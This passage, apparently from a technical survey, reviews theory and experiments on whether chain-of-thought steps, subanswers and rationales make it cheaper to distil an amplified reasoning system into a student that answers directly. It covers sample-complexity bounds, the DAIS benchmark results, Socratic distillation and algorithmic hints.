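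Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, removed the remaining log T. For any class with a finite VC dimension, the number of examples a learner needs with full chains doesn't depend on T. With final answers alone, they found that it can grow at almost any rate from constant to linear. If a rate r(T) never falls as T increases, and r(T₁ + T₂) is never more than r(T₁) + r(T₂), then some class has a sample complexity proportional to r(T). Going from one step to 100 could therefore leave the number of examples needed with final answers alone unchanged, multiply it by 10 (if r is the square root of T), or multiply it by 100.

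They also proved that no counterpart of the VC dimension can both identify exactly the classes with slower-than-linear growth and give a slower-than-linear bound for each. A transcript's length is therefore a poor guide to how much it helps. A hundred-step procedure could be as easy to learn from final answers as a one-step procedure, or a hundred times harder, and theory provides no general test of which.

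Two later papers found the best possible rates for learning from full chains. Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, proved that learning to reproduce an entire chain takes at most a constant factor more examples than learning the single-step rule takes in the worst case. This is surprising because one wrong token makes the whole chain count as wrong. The learner used in the proof is impractical because, for every new question, it must build a huge graph of all the chains that rules in the class could generate.

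A much simpler method achieves the same rate when tokens are 0 or 1. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) trains several models on random resamples of the data and lets them vote on every token. For chains of T tokens and a failure probability of δ, it needs about log₂(2T/δ) models, so chains of 1,000 tokens need 16 models for 95% confidence. The vote needs only a majority to be right at each step, and different models can fail at different steps. A single model has to be right at every step, which in the worst case brings the log T back. The trainer can then distill the vote into one model, which still writes out the full chain. This takes on the order of n log(nT) extra questions without answers, where n is the number of training chains.

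### How much one chain is worth

These results describe how the requirement grows with length, but someone deciding whether to save transcripts would like to know how many final answers one transcript can replace. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, defined a quantity that estimates this. In their setting, a hypothesis h gives both an answer and a set of visible steps for every question. The true hypothesis is h*. For any other hypothesis h, they define

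I(h*, h) = −ln P(h gives the same steps and the same answer as h*),

where P is the probability over random questions. If the two hypotheses rarely match completely, I is large and a few examples are enough to tell them apart. The chain-of-thought information at error level ε, written I(ε), is the smallest value of I(h*, h) over all hypotheses whose answers are wrong on more than a fraction ε of questions. It measures how easily the steps and answers together expose the hardest bad hypothesis to detect.

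The proof that this quantity controls the number of examples is short. A bad hypothesis matches one random training example with probability at most e^(−I(ε)), so it matches all m of them with probability at most e^(−m·I(ε)). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses in the class H. If m is at least

(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / I(ε),

the chance that any of them survives is at most δ. The learner can then pick any hypothesis that fits all the steps and answers it has seen. With final answers alone, the same argument gives a similar formula with ε in place of I(ε). The ratio I(ε)/ε is therefore an estimate of how many final answers one full example is worth.

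Suppose the target is 1% error, and every hypothesis that gets more than 1% of answers wrong also differs from the truth, in its visible steps or its answer, on at least half of all questions. Such a hypothesis matches the truth on at most half of them, so I is at least −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Dividing by 0.01 shows that the learner needs about 69 times fewer examples. With a million hypotheses and 95% confidence, the numerator is 13.8 + 3.0 = 16.8, and the learner needs 25 full examples instead of about 1,680 final answers.

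The condition is demanding because it must hold for every bad hypothesis. If the class also contains a hypothesis that reproduces all the steps correctly and then gives the wrong answer on 1.1% of questions, I falls to about 0.011 and nearly all of the saving disappears. For s^13(1), such a hypothesis could be a student that gets both sixth powers right but sometimes makes a mistake in the final lookup. In general, if a class allows any set of steps to go with any set of answers, seeing the steps doesn't help in learning the answers. At the other extreme, if the steps in a single example reveal the entire rule, I is infinite and one example is enough.

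Altabaa and colleagues also proved a lower bound. If the learner sees fewer than ln(1/δ)/I(ε) full examples, then with probability at least δ, some hypothesis with an error rate of at least ε still fits all of them. The dependence on I is therefore not a product of loose analysis, although this bound doesn't include the size of the class.

They tested the estimate on two kinds of simple machine. The first was the finite automaton, which reads a string one symbol at a time, moving between a fixed set of states, and accepts the string if the last state it reaches is a particular one. The final answer is "accept" or "reject", and the steps are the states the automaton passes through. For strings of 10 symbols, the theory predicted that full examples would be about 600 times as valuable as final answers for learning the automaton perfectly. In simulations with 500 trials per dataset size, they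 were between 100 and 1,000 times as valuable. Longer strings made each full example more valuable, probably because the automaton used more of its transitions while reading them.

Altabaa and colleagues also found that revealing only the first few states of the path helped. Each extra state made an example more valuable, until the gains levelled off because the early states had already ruled out most wrong automata. This result comes from one randomly chosen automaton, but if transcripts behave the same way, a trainer might get most of the benefit from a few well-chosen subanswers.

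The second machine was a linear threshold rule. It multiplies each of the last eight bits by a weight of −1, 0 or 1 and outputs 1 if the sum is at least zero. After 16 repetitions, the last bit is the answer. The theory predicted a saving of about 6-fold, and the simulation showed about 5-fold. The two cases used the same kind of supervision and chains of similar length, yet their savings differed by a factor of around 100. Both simulations used a learner that listed every hypothesis consistent with the data and picked one at random. Nobody can do that with a neural network, so these figures measure how much information the steps contained, and gradient training may capture less of it.

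### A limit on the saving

The results so far assume that a question always produces the same chain. Language models usually sample their tokens at random, and so do amplified systems built from them. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) studies a rule that gives the probability of each value of the next token, where tokens are again 0 or 1. The learner has to estimate the probability that the last token is 1, and ε is now the average KL divergence between the true probability and the estimate.

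They proved a limit on how much chains can save. Let M be the length of the chain, and let m_CoT and m_e2e be the numbers of examples needed with full chains and with final tokens only ("e2e" stands for end to end). For any class of rules and any ε up to 1, at a confidence of two-thirds,

m_e2e(ε) ≤ (40M/ε) × (1 + m_CoT(ε/24)).

Suppose that n full chains would be enough to learn the rule. The learner in the proof takes n questions and trains one predictor for each possible way of filling in their nM missing tokens. One of these 2^(nM) predictors must have been trained on the real chains. The learner then uses fresh final answers to combine the predictors into one that is nearly as good as the best of them. The number of answers this takes grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors, divided by ε, which gives the factor M/ε.

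In practice this limit is very loose. If 100 chains of 16 tokens are enough for the stricter accuracy of ε/24, and ε is 0.01, final-answer training could need up to 6.5 million examples under the formula. Doron-Arad and colleagues showed that this is not just slack in the proof by building classes where the saving is of order M/ε, even though the chain learner has to be more accurate than the final-answer learner by a fixed factor.

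The formula compares the two learners at different accuracies. If both have to reach exactly the same ε, the saving can exceed M/ε by any factor. The cases that show this are tuned to the chosen ε, so that a learner with chains just meets the target and a learner without them just misses it. A slightly looser target could change the result completely, so any claim about how many training examples the steps save should include the whole accuracy curve.

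The figure is more moderate in a more natural case, a logistic rule, where the probability of the next token depends on a weighted sum of the last d tokens. With chains of length d², a learner needs roughly d/ε full chains or d²/ε final answers, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the rule uses the last 100 tokens, one full chain replaces roughly 100 final answers.

### When the answers contain enough information but training can't use it

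The learner that fills in missing tokens also shows why counting examples isn't enough to estimate what intermediate steps could save. The final answers contain enough information to find the rule, but with 100 chains of 16 tokens, the learner would have to train 2^1600 predictors, which no computer could do.

Linear threshold rules have the same problem. Joshi and colleagues showed that learning a rule that uses the last d bits takes at most on the order of d² final answers, however long the chain is. A learner that sees the full chain can also find suitable weights quickly, because each observed token gives one linear inequality that the weights must satisfy, and linear programming solves such systems efficiently. But if certain small circuits are hard to learn, no algorithm can learn the rule from final answers alone in time polynomial in d, T and the length of the question. That hardness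 assumption would follow from the difficulty of inverting RSA encryption, among other things.

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) gives an example that is easier to picture. The input is a string of d bits, half of which matter, and the learner doesn't know which half. It must predict the parity of the bits that matter, meaning whether the number of 1s among them is odd or even. With 32 bits there are about 600 million possible sets of 16. A few dozen examples usually identify the right set, and a program that solves linear equations can find it quickly. Gradient descent can't find it efficiently, because training gives no sign that a guess is getting closer. A model that has found 15 of the 16 bits still does no better than chance, since the missing bit flips the answer half the time.

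Intermediate answers remove this difficulty. Wies and colleagues pair up the relevant bits and give the parity of each pair, then the parity of each pair of pairs, and so on up to the final answer. For 32 input bits, there are 15 labels, counting the answer. Each of the first eight labels is the parity of two input bits, so a model has to find the right pair among only 496. Each of the other seven depends on two earlier labels. With these labels, a simple recurrent network provably learns the task in a number of training steps that grows polynomially with d, whereas with only the final answer the number grows exponentially.

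They also trained a Transformer the size of BERT-base, a language model from 2018. It learned the 32-bit task easily with the intermediate labels, but learned nothing about it in more than two million steps without them. The negative theorem applies only to full gradient descent, which uses the exact average gradient at each step. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses random samples, can learn parities from specially chosen starting weights. The experiment suggests that ordinary random starting weights don't help in practice.

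Wies and colleagues extended the result to every function computable in polynomial time. Any such function has a circuit of logic gates, and the output of each gate can serve as an intermediate label. With these labels, a network can learn the function efficiently. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn some of these functions from final answers alone. This is a strong argument for intermediate supervision in principle, but the proof requires a label for every gate, and they leave open whether a few labels would give a similar advantage. A question-splitting system usually records a handful of subanswers, each of which may require a long calculation.

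### Why a direct-answer student may not get the same saving

In most of these results, the learned model takes the same steps in use. The parity network predicts the first label, takes that prediction as input to predict the next, and continues to the last. Its chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of its error rates on the individual labels, so 15 labels with 0.1% error each give at most 1.5%. Joshi and colleagues' learner finds a single-step rule and then applies it T times. A direct-answer student has to produce the last token without generating the earlier ones. If the calculation doesn't fit in a single pass through the network, learning the single-step rule perfectly won't help.

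The framework of Altabaa and colleagues is less restrictive, because a hypothesis only has to provide an answer and some steps, in any order. It could describe a student with separate outputs for the answer and the subanswers, where the trainer discards the subanswer output after training. The formula for the saving would still hold, but only for hypotheses that such a student could represent. If the two outputs share little of the network, the student could get the subanswers right and the answer wrong, and the quantity I would be close to ε. Whether the student gains anything therefore depends on how far learning the subanswers forces it to learn computations that the answer also needs. The theorems don't settle this, so it has to be tested experimentally.

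All of the deterministic results also assume that some hypothesis in the student's class reproduces every step. Under this assumption, I(ε) is never smaller than ε, so adding steps can't increase the number of examples needed. Steps can do harm if the assumption fails. Altabaa and colleagues describe a class that can fit all the answers but can't reproduce the steps on any question. Every hypothesis in it has the same error when steps and answers are scored together, so the training data can't help a learner that minimises this error choose between them. A learner trained on the answers alone would do well. A small student faces a milder form of this risk if it uses much of its capacity on subanswers it can't learn.

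The theorems are also about copying the teacher, because the "true" rule is whatever produced the training data. A deterministic teacher that makes systematic errors satisfies the assumptions, and the student learns those errors too. A teacher that errs at random violates the assumptions. If each of the seven answers in the tree for s^13(1) is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, about 30% of trees contain at least one error. A correct student would fail to match those transcripts, so keeping only hypotheses that fit every example would rule it out. Doron-Arad and colleagues allow for random steps, but their learner has to predict how often the teacher gives each answer, including the wrong ones.

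One way around the first problem is to train two students. The first learns from full transcripts and writes out its steps, as the theorems assume. It then answers a large number of new questions, and the direct-answer student trains on its final answers. The theorems can support using fewer examples in the first stage, where each example requires a run of the slow system. The second stage may need as many question-answer pairs as before, but the first student produces them with less compute than the slow system would. The predictor H′ had the first student's role in the 2018 amplification experiments. This approach reduces calls to the slow system, but total training compute may well go up.

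Whether this or any other use of the steps would help depends on why the baseline falls short.

| What holds the direct-answer student back | Effect of more final answers | Possible effect of intermediate steps |
|---|---|---|
| Too little information about the teacher's rule | Accuracy rises steadily | The student reaches the same accuracy with fewer questions |
| Training can't find a rule that fits | Little change at any affordable scale | Training can find the rule one piece at a time |
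| The calculation doesn't fit in one pass | Accuracy levels off | None, unless the student can write the steps down |

The mathematics student of Yu and colleagues could belong in any of these rows, and repeating the experiment with 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 7,461 pairs would help to place it. If accuracy rose with the number of pairs, the student was short of information, and a model that reasons in writing could easily supply more pairs. If accuracy stayed near 7%, the trainer could check whether the student fits its own training answers. A good fit wouldn't prove that the student had found a method, because a large network may memorise several thousand answers. A poor fit after thousands of training steps would suggest a problem with the search or the network's capacity. To tell those two apart, the trainer could try problems with fewer reasoning steps, which should be easy for a single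 pass, and see whether adding the subanswers makes them learnable.

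## Adding subanswers as training examples

A subanswer can teach the student something only if it is better than the answer the student would have given. In the 2018 version of iterated amplification, it is usually no better, because the system splits each question only once and the student itself answers the subquestions.

A short calculation shows what happens when a student trains on its own answers. Suppose that it gives answer j to a subquestion with probability pⱼ. Training on a target pushes the student's raw score for j (the number it converts into a probability) by an amount proportional to 1 − pⱼ if j is the target and to −pⱼ if it isn't. When the student has drawn the target from its own distribution, j is the target with probability pⱼ, so the average push is proportional to

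pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) + (1 − pⱼ)(−pⱼ) = 0.

The pushes cancel for every answer, so on average the student learns nothing. If the system records the student's most probable answer instead, training makes the student more confident in that answer whether or not it is right. Christiano and colleagues used a running average over about 1,000 training batches for subanswers, so training on those subanswers would also have pulled the student slightly back towards its earlier behaviour.

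Training a student on its own answers can help somewhat if the trainer filters them, as Yu and colleagues did with majority votes in the last-letter task. A single unfiltered subanswer from the current student doesn't provide this benefit.

### Where informative subanswers come from

A subanswer becomes a useful training target once the system has split its subquestion too. Suppose the student is right 95% of the time on third powers of a permutation s but only 60% of the time on sixth powers. When the system splits s^13(1) once, the transcript's answer to s^6(1) comes directly from the student. If the trainer then poses s^6(1) as a new top-level question, the system splits it into two questions about s^3. If the student's errors are independent, both answers are right about 90% of the time, far above the student's 60% on sixth powers, so the student can learn a lot from the result.

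This works even when the original transcript contains a mistake. If the student answers 3 to s^6(1) instead of 4, the system's next subquestion is s^6(3), which doesn't help find s^13(1). But s^6(3) still has a correct answer, 2, so asking it separately gives a valid training pair.

The alternative is to unroll the whole tree. Every branch then ends in lookups, so all seven answers for s^13(1) are right as long as the splitting rule is right, however weak the student is. Unrolling takes more computation for each top-level question and changes the mix of training data. Of the 31 answers in the tree for the 63rd power, 16 concern the third power and one concerns the 63rd, so if a student trained on every node, about half of its examples would be the easiest questions.

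Christiano and colleagues sampled questions so that every subquestion of a likely question was also reasonably likely to be asked on its own. Their student therefore trained on good answers to subquestions, which the procedure treated as ordinary final answers. Adding the subanswers from the transcripts would have repeated the same questions with worse targets.

Those targets could be much worse in their graph-distance task. To find the first vertex on the shortest path from x to y, the system asks the student that same question. It then gets a second candidate, either another answer from the student or a random neighbour of x, and keeps whichever is closer to y. The recorded subanswer is the student's first guess, while the final answer is the candidate the system kept. Training on both would give the student two conflicting targets for the same question.

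Outside artificial tasks, a trainer usually starts with the questions people want answered, and these may not include the subquestions. Christiano and colleagues leave it to the system's designer to build a broader set of questions. Old transcripts list the subquestions the system needed, so a trainer can pose those to the system as new questions and add the results to the student's data.

### Three formats for the same subanswer

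Suppose the trainer now has a good answer to the second subquestion of s^13(1), namely s^6(4) = 3. The trainer can show this answer to the student in three ways.

| Format | What the student reads | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | The permutation, and "Where do six steps from 4 lead?" | 3 |
| Conditioned | The permutation, the question s^13(1), "Six steps from 1 lead to 4", and "Where do six more steps lead?" | 3 |
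| Single sequence | The permutation and the question s^13(1) | "Six steps from 1 lead to 4. Six more lead to 3. One more leads to 7. Answer: 7" |

With the independent and conditioned formats, the trainer can add a separate record that pairs the original question with its final answer. The student then practises answering directly, and the way it is used doesn't have to change. The single-sequence format is close to an ordinary written rationale. The student learns to give the final answer after writing the subanswers, so it gets no practice at answering without them.

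The choice between independent and conditioned examples matters most when a subquestion depends on earlier answers. The student can't answer "Where do six more steps lead?" without knowing where the first six led. Iterated amplification mostly avoids this problem because a separate copy of the student answers each subquestion, so the subquestion has to make sense without the rest of the transcript. If someone instead cuts written reasoning into pieces afterwards, the pieces may not make sense on their own.

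### DAIS, a test with direct answers

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DAIS*, compared several of these options for students that answer directly. DAIS stands for Dependency-Aware Intermediate QA Supervision, and its records use the conditioned format. Its teacher wasn't a question-splitting system. They took one large model's written reasoning and cut it into subquestions as follows:

1. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model, writes a rationale and an answer for each training question.
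2. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rejects the rationale if its answer differs from the benchmark's correct answer, or if the reasoning is unsupported or contradictory. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then gets up to two attempts of its own. If both fail, the question leaves the training set for every method.
3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro divides the surviving rationale into two to five subtasks, each with a question and a short answer.
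4. Each subtask becomes a training record. From the second subtask on, the input also contains the earlier subquestions and their answers. A separate record pairs the original question alone with the correct final answer.

In two of the four benchmarks, the task is to decide whether a described case is permitted by, prohibited by or unrelated to the GDPR (the EU's data-protection law) or the EU's AI Act. In one case, a company stored users' passwords without encryption and failed to report a data breach. The first subtask is to extract the legally relevant facts, such as who controlled the data. The second is to name the relevant articles of the law (32, 33 and 34), with the extracted facts in the input. The third is to give the verdict, with both earlier answers in the input. The other two benchmarks are MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, and FOLIO, where the task is to decide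 whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises.

They sampled 1,000 training questions per benchmark before filtering and trained four Qwen students with 3 to 8 billion parameters each. The table gives the students' average accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Before training | Final answers only | Rationale, then answer | Independent subanswers | Conditioned subanswers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
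| GDPR | 75.6 | 77.2 | 76.2 | 71.4 | 79.9 |
| AI Act | 52.3 | 53.1 | 53.3 | 48.9 | 58.9 |
| MedQA | 76.5 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 78.5 | 81.5 |
| FOLIO | 64.4 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 65.5 | 68.4 |

Conditioned subanswers gave the best average on every benchmark and the best result in 15 of the 16 pairings of student and benchmark. Independent subanswers gave a worse average than final answers alone on all four benchmarks, and on the two legal benchmarks the students did worse than before training.

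The gain on the AI Act came mostly from two weak students. The test set has equal numbers of the three verdicts, so guessing would score about 33%. After training on final answers, the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 students scored only 36.4% and 40.4%, about the same as before training. Adding conditioned subanswers raised their scores to 47.2% and 48.6%. The two newer Qwen3 students started above 60% and gained only 1 to 3 points over training on final answers alone. This looks like a case where final answers alone give too little training signal and the steps make the task learnable. Better data could still help a lot, since a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers trained for this kind of legal reasoning scored 78%.

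Some of the smaller differences may be noise. FOLIO has 200 test questions, so a gain of 2.6 points is about five questions per student. Wang and colleagues averaged three runs, but the standard deviations they report are identical for all four students in each row, so it is hard to judge how much any one student's results varied.

### Why independent subanswers did worse

Wang and colleagues didn't test why independent subanswers fell below final answers alone, but their data make some explanations more likely than others.

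The extra records may have reduced training on the final question, which is the one tested. On the legal benchmarks, each question produces three subtask records and one final-answer record. If every method ran for the same number of training steps, the final-answer records got about a quarter of the updates they got in the final-answer baseline. Wang and colleagues describe the optimisation budget as equal across methods, though they also say their experiment on dataset size didn't equalise steps or tokens. Students with conditioned subanswers had just as many extra records and still improved, so dilution could explain why adding records hurt performance but not why the two formats differed.

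The two formats differ only in whether the student sees the earlier answers. Without them, the legal student has to work out the relevant facts internally before it can name the articles, and the third subtask becomes a rewording of the original question. With independent subanswers, the student therefore still has to do the same hard reasoning without written steps, but on more questions.

The size of the losses fits this explanation. Adding independent subanswers lowers the score by 5.8 points on the GDPR and 4.2 on the AI Act compared with training on final answers alone, but by only 0.6 on MedQA and 0.3 on FOLIO. In one MedQA example, a man wakes with severe pain in his big toe joint after eating seafood. The first subquestion asks for the diagnosis, and the second asks which class of drug to choose for an acute gout attack. Because the second question already mentions gout, removing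 the earlier answer loses very little information. One example can't establish the pattern for the whole benchmark, but it shows that a subquestion's wording can supply the information that conditioning on earlier answers would provide.

Training on independent records also gives the student no practice at combining subanswers. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports an extreme example of models failing to combine facts. Four language models, including GPT-4o, learned invented facts through fine-tuning. They recalled each fact perfectly and could combine two of them in writing, but did no better than chance when they had to combine them in a direct answer. The student's task may be easier, because it can read the permutation in its input when answering s^13(1), whereas those models had to retrieve both facts from memory. But it still has to chain two sixth powers and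 a lookup in one pass, and knowing that s^6(1) = 4 and s^6(4) = 3 doesn't guarantee that it can.

### The controls and the saving in questions

The conditioned format also makes training records longer and puts them in a recognisable order, either of which could have produced the gain. Wang and colleagues ran controls for both. These are the accuracies of the 7-billion-parameter student in percent:

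| Training records | AI Act | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 40.8 | 85.0 |
| Final answers only | 40.4 | 84.5 |
| Text of matched length | 44.0 | 81.4 |
| Subtasks with order markers but no earlier answers | 38.2 | 82.0 |
| Subtasks with mismatched earlier answers | 40.0 | 81.2 |
| Independent subanswers | 41.8 | 81.8 |
| Conditioned subanswers | 48.6 | 87.2 |

The mismatched-answer control is the most informative, because its records look just like the conditioned ones but contain earlier answers that don't belong to the question. These answers are in the input, so the student never learns to write them. On the AI Act, using mismatched answers eliminated the whole gain. On MedQA, every kind of extra record except the correctly conditioned one left the student worse than training on final answers alone. Adding text therefore seems to do some harm, which valid earlier answers more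 than offset.

Longer targets accounted for some of the benefit. On the AI Act, training on text of matched length produced 3.6 of the 8.2 points gained over training on final answers alone. The evidence is weaker for the 4-billion-parameter student, which scored 76.6% on MedQA with text of matched length and 76.9% with conditioned subanswers. Some of the figures reported for this student are also inconsistent. Its AI Act score with conditioned subanswers is 65.8% in the main results but 63.8% in the comparison with the controls, where final answers alone reach 63.2%. Its MedQA score with independent subanswers is 75.0% in one set of results and 57.4% in the other.

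Training on partial versions of the records didn't work. On the GDPR, the 7-billion-parameter student scored between 89.6% and 89.9% when trained on records from any one of the three subtasks, compared with 90.4% for final answers alone and 95.4% for the full conditioned set. It also stayed close to the baseline when the records contained only the plan, only the subquestions or only the subanswers. The automaton learner of Altabaa and colleagues gained from the first few steps alone, but it could use any clue to eliminate wrong rules, whereas a language model in ordinary training may need to see how one step leads to the next.

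Wang and colleagues measured efficiency by training the same student on 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the questions.

| Share of questions | GDPR, final answers | GDPR, conditioned | MedQA, final answers | MedQA, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.8 | 89.6 | 81.6 | 83.2 |
| 25% | 86.6 | 94.2 | 81.2 | 85.2 |
| 50% | 86.2 | 95.0 | 82.8 | 85.4 |
| 100% | 90.4 | 95.4 | 84.5 | 87.2 |

On the GDPR questions, training on a quarter of the questions with conditioned subanswers beat training on all of them with final answers alone. Each GDPR question yields four records, so a quarter of the questions gives about as many records as the full final-answer set. The 3.8-point gain therefore doesn't come from having more records, although the conditioned records are longer and take more compute to process. The MedQA result is less impressive because the untrained student already scored 85.0%, and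 training on a quarter of the questions with conditioned subanswers barely brought it back to that score.

The experiment used the benchmark's correct answers to filter the rationales and as the final targets, and the model that wrote the MedQA subtasks could also see them. The results therefore measure accuracy on questions with an answer key, and are only weak evidence of fidelity to the teacher. A trainer could not filter rationales this way if the amplified system worked on questions that nobody can answer, and some subanswers would then be wrong.

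### Socratic distillation

Training small models on subquestions and subanswers is older than DAIS. Shridhar, Stolfo and Sachan (2022), in *Distilling Reasoning Capabilities into Smaller Language Models*, called their version Socratic chain of thought. They used the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to write subquestions and any missing solution steps, then trained much smaller GPT-2 models on the results. Their unified student writes all the subquestions and subanswers in one sequence before the final answer. Their iterative version uses two students, one to ask the subquestions and another to answer each one with the earlier ones in its input. Both versions still write out every step when in use.

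The table gives the 774-million-parameter student's accuracy in percent. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and SVAMP contains short arithmetic word problems.

| Training material | GSM8K | StrategyQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 4.6 | 61.1 | 7.4 |
| Steps or facts without subquestions | 14.1 | 62.8 | 23.6 |
| Subquestions and subanswers, one sequence | 13.3 | 59.5 | 17.5 |
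| Subquestions and subanswers, two students | 17.9 | 61.3 | 18.1 |

On the two arithmetic benchmarks, most of the improvement over training on final answers came from including steps of any kind. Subquestions brought a further improvement on GSM8K when two students shared the work, but on SVAMP this student did worse with subquestions than with plain steps. Shridhar and colleagues blame the StrategyQA results on the supplied facts, which often didn't form a logical sequence leading to the answer. When they reversed the procedure, starting from human-written subquestions and having GPT-3 write matching answers, accuracy rose to 66.4%. As in DAIS, intermediate material worked better when each piece led to the next.

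They also trained the student to write the whole chain of steps itself, so that it wouldn't need subquestions when in use. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 17.9% to 8.2%. That student could still write out its working, so a student that answers directly might lose even more. But GPT-2 was a weak model even in 2022, and DAIS found gains when students answered directly, using students that had learned far more before this training.

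*Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to write subquestions for each problem. The subquestions guide a second model's attempts, so that more attempts reach the correct answer and the second model has more good solutions to learn from. The method doesn't treat subanswers as training targets in themselves.

### Step hints in algorithmic reasoning

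Training with and without intermediate steps has a longer history in research on teaching neural networks to run textbook algorithms. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) presents a standard set of such tasks, including sorting, searching and finding shortest paths. Besides inputs and outputs, the training data contain hints, which record the algorithm's state after each step. For bubble sort, a hint gives the current order of the elements and the two that the algorithm will compare next.

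A typical model applies the same small network repeatedly, roughly once per step of the algorithm. The training loss adds the error on the hints to the error on the final output. At test time the model sees only the input, which is often much larger than any in training. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) explains that hints became standard because a model that has learned the algorithm's steps should be able to keep applying them to larger inputs, where a model that has learned patterns in the training data would fail.

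Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, found that much of the apparent benefit of hints came from an unfair comparison. A model with hints feeds its predicted hints back into the network at the next step, which adds a stage of computation. Earlier researchers had removed that stage along with the hints. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova kept it but placed no constraint on how the model used it. They also removed information about the elements' positions where the answer didn't depend on it, and set the number of steps by a simple rule based on input size. Without hints, their model beat the standard model with hints on 14 of 18 tasks.

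For sorting, they added a training term that encourages the network to treat two lists alike when their elements are in the same relative order. This raised the score to 98.7%, compared with 95.2% for the best method with hints. The term trains the model to ignore differences that don't affect the solution, without specifying which steps to take.

Hints were still useful. Hint-ReLIC, the strongest method that used hints, led on 10 of the 17 tasks where they could compare it. On the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest path between every pair of points in a graph, Hint-ReLIC scored 72% and their model scored 42%. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026) still builds on hints, and reports better results when the model also learns how different hints relate to each other.

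Later work explains how models can train on hints without benefiting from them. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, trained the standard model with hints to sort lists of 16 numbers. The error on the final output fell quickly, but the error on the hints barely moved. The network had learned a faster method and largely did not follow the insertion sort it was supposed to learn. When the researchers decoded its internal state after every step, they found that the state already contained the sorted order by step 4 for 32 of the 64 test lists, whereas insertion sort needed at least 14 steps for every list.

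They then built a model that couldn't take this shortcut. It has to compress its state into a few discrete labels after every step, and it can swap only neighbouring elements. After training on lists of 16, it sorted lists of 64 and 128 perfectly. They also had to supervise a signal showing whether the current element had reached its place. Without that signal, the model sorted no lists correctly, even at length 16, although it still had labels for every element at every step. A set of subanswers that looks nearly complete can therefore still lack one that the model can't learn without supervision.

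Fitting the hints doesn't guarantee that a model learns a correct method. The graph-search model in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (2026) fits every hint in training, but on graphs outside its training range it marks points as reached before the search gets to them.

Whether hints help also depends on the task. Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026), in *FloydNet*, trained a different kind of network on all 30 algorithms in the benchmark, with and without hints. Hints improved results on six. Depth-first search, a way of exploring a graph, rose from 75% to 100%, and three of the other five build their solution from a table of answers to smaller problems, much as a question-splitting system does. But hints lowered Floyd–Warshall, which works in a similar way, from 96% to 64%, and binary search from 94% to 25%. The version with hints ran out of memory on nine tasks. Memory limits also kept its networks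 to 8 layers, while those without hints had 32 to 80, so the comparison favoured training without hints.

### When subanswers are likely to help

Hints constrain a student more than subanswers need to. A hint specifies the network's state at a particular step, which forces the network to follow one method. An independent pair such as s^6(1) = 4 only states a fact about the permutation, so a student that has found the cycle shortcut can learn the pair without giving up the shortcut. Conditioned records are more restrictive because they train the student to go from particular earlier answers to the next one, but they don't require it to do so when it answers the original question. The failures of hints are therefore stronger evidence against forcing a method on the student than against adding subanswers as separate examples.

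Independent records are a reasonable starting point when the amplified system's subquestions are self-contained. If a subquestion depends on information from an earlier answer, the trainer can either add that information to the subquestion or use the conditioned format. Conditioned records also teach the student how to combine answers, which could justify their longer inputs even when every subquestion is self-contained.

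The most useful subanswers are those where splitting the question improves most on the student's direct answer. In the earlier example, splitting raised accuracy on sixth powers from 60% to 90%, but it could add at most 5 points on third powers, where the student was already 95% accurate. As the student improves, the useful subquestions are higher in the tree, and the trainer should drop the easy ones at the bottom.

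Keeping only the subanswers that differ from what the student would have answered removes a lot of redundant training, but it can more than double the error rate of the targets. Suppose that the split system is right 90% of the time and the student 60%, that their errors are independent, and that they never make the same mistake. They then disagree on 46% of questions. The system is right on 36% of all questions where they disagree, or about 78% of the disagreements, so the error rate of the targets rises from 10% to 22%. Choosing whole types of subquestion on which the student is weak avoids this problem because it keeps the cases where system and student agree.

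Final-answer records also need to keep their share of the training. A trainer can add subanswers while holding the number of updates on original questions fixed. This takes more compute, but it ensures that any drop in performance isn't caused by training less on those questions. If the compute budget is fixed, the trainer should try several proportions, because the best one probably depends on how much the student can still learn from final answers.

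None of these experiments used the subanswers of a real question-splitting system to train a student that answers directly. Testing this on the permutation task would take little compute. One student could train on the top-level answers of unrolled trees, a second on those plus independent subanswers, and a third on those plus conditioned subanswers, with equal numbers of updates on the top-level questions. If subanswers help mainly by making hard questions learnable, the gains should be small for low powers, larger for powers the first student fails to learn, and absent for powers too high for any student to compute in one pass.

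## Adding rationales and deciding where they go

In the earlier example, the rationale for s^13(1) = 7 was "Thirteen is twice six plus one. Six steps from 1 lead to 4, six more lead to 3, and one more leads to 7." A student that writes this before answering can use each sentence to work out the next. But it has to write about 25 words to give a one-word answer, so it is no longer a direct-answer student. The trainer can avoid this extra writing by putting the rationale somewhere other than before the answer during training.

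| Where the rationale goes | What the student writes in training | What it writes in use |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | The rationale, then 7 | The rationale, then 7 |
| After the answer | 7, then the rationale | 7, and it can stop there |
| In a separate task | 7 for one version of the question, the rationale for another | 7 |
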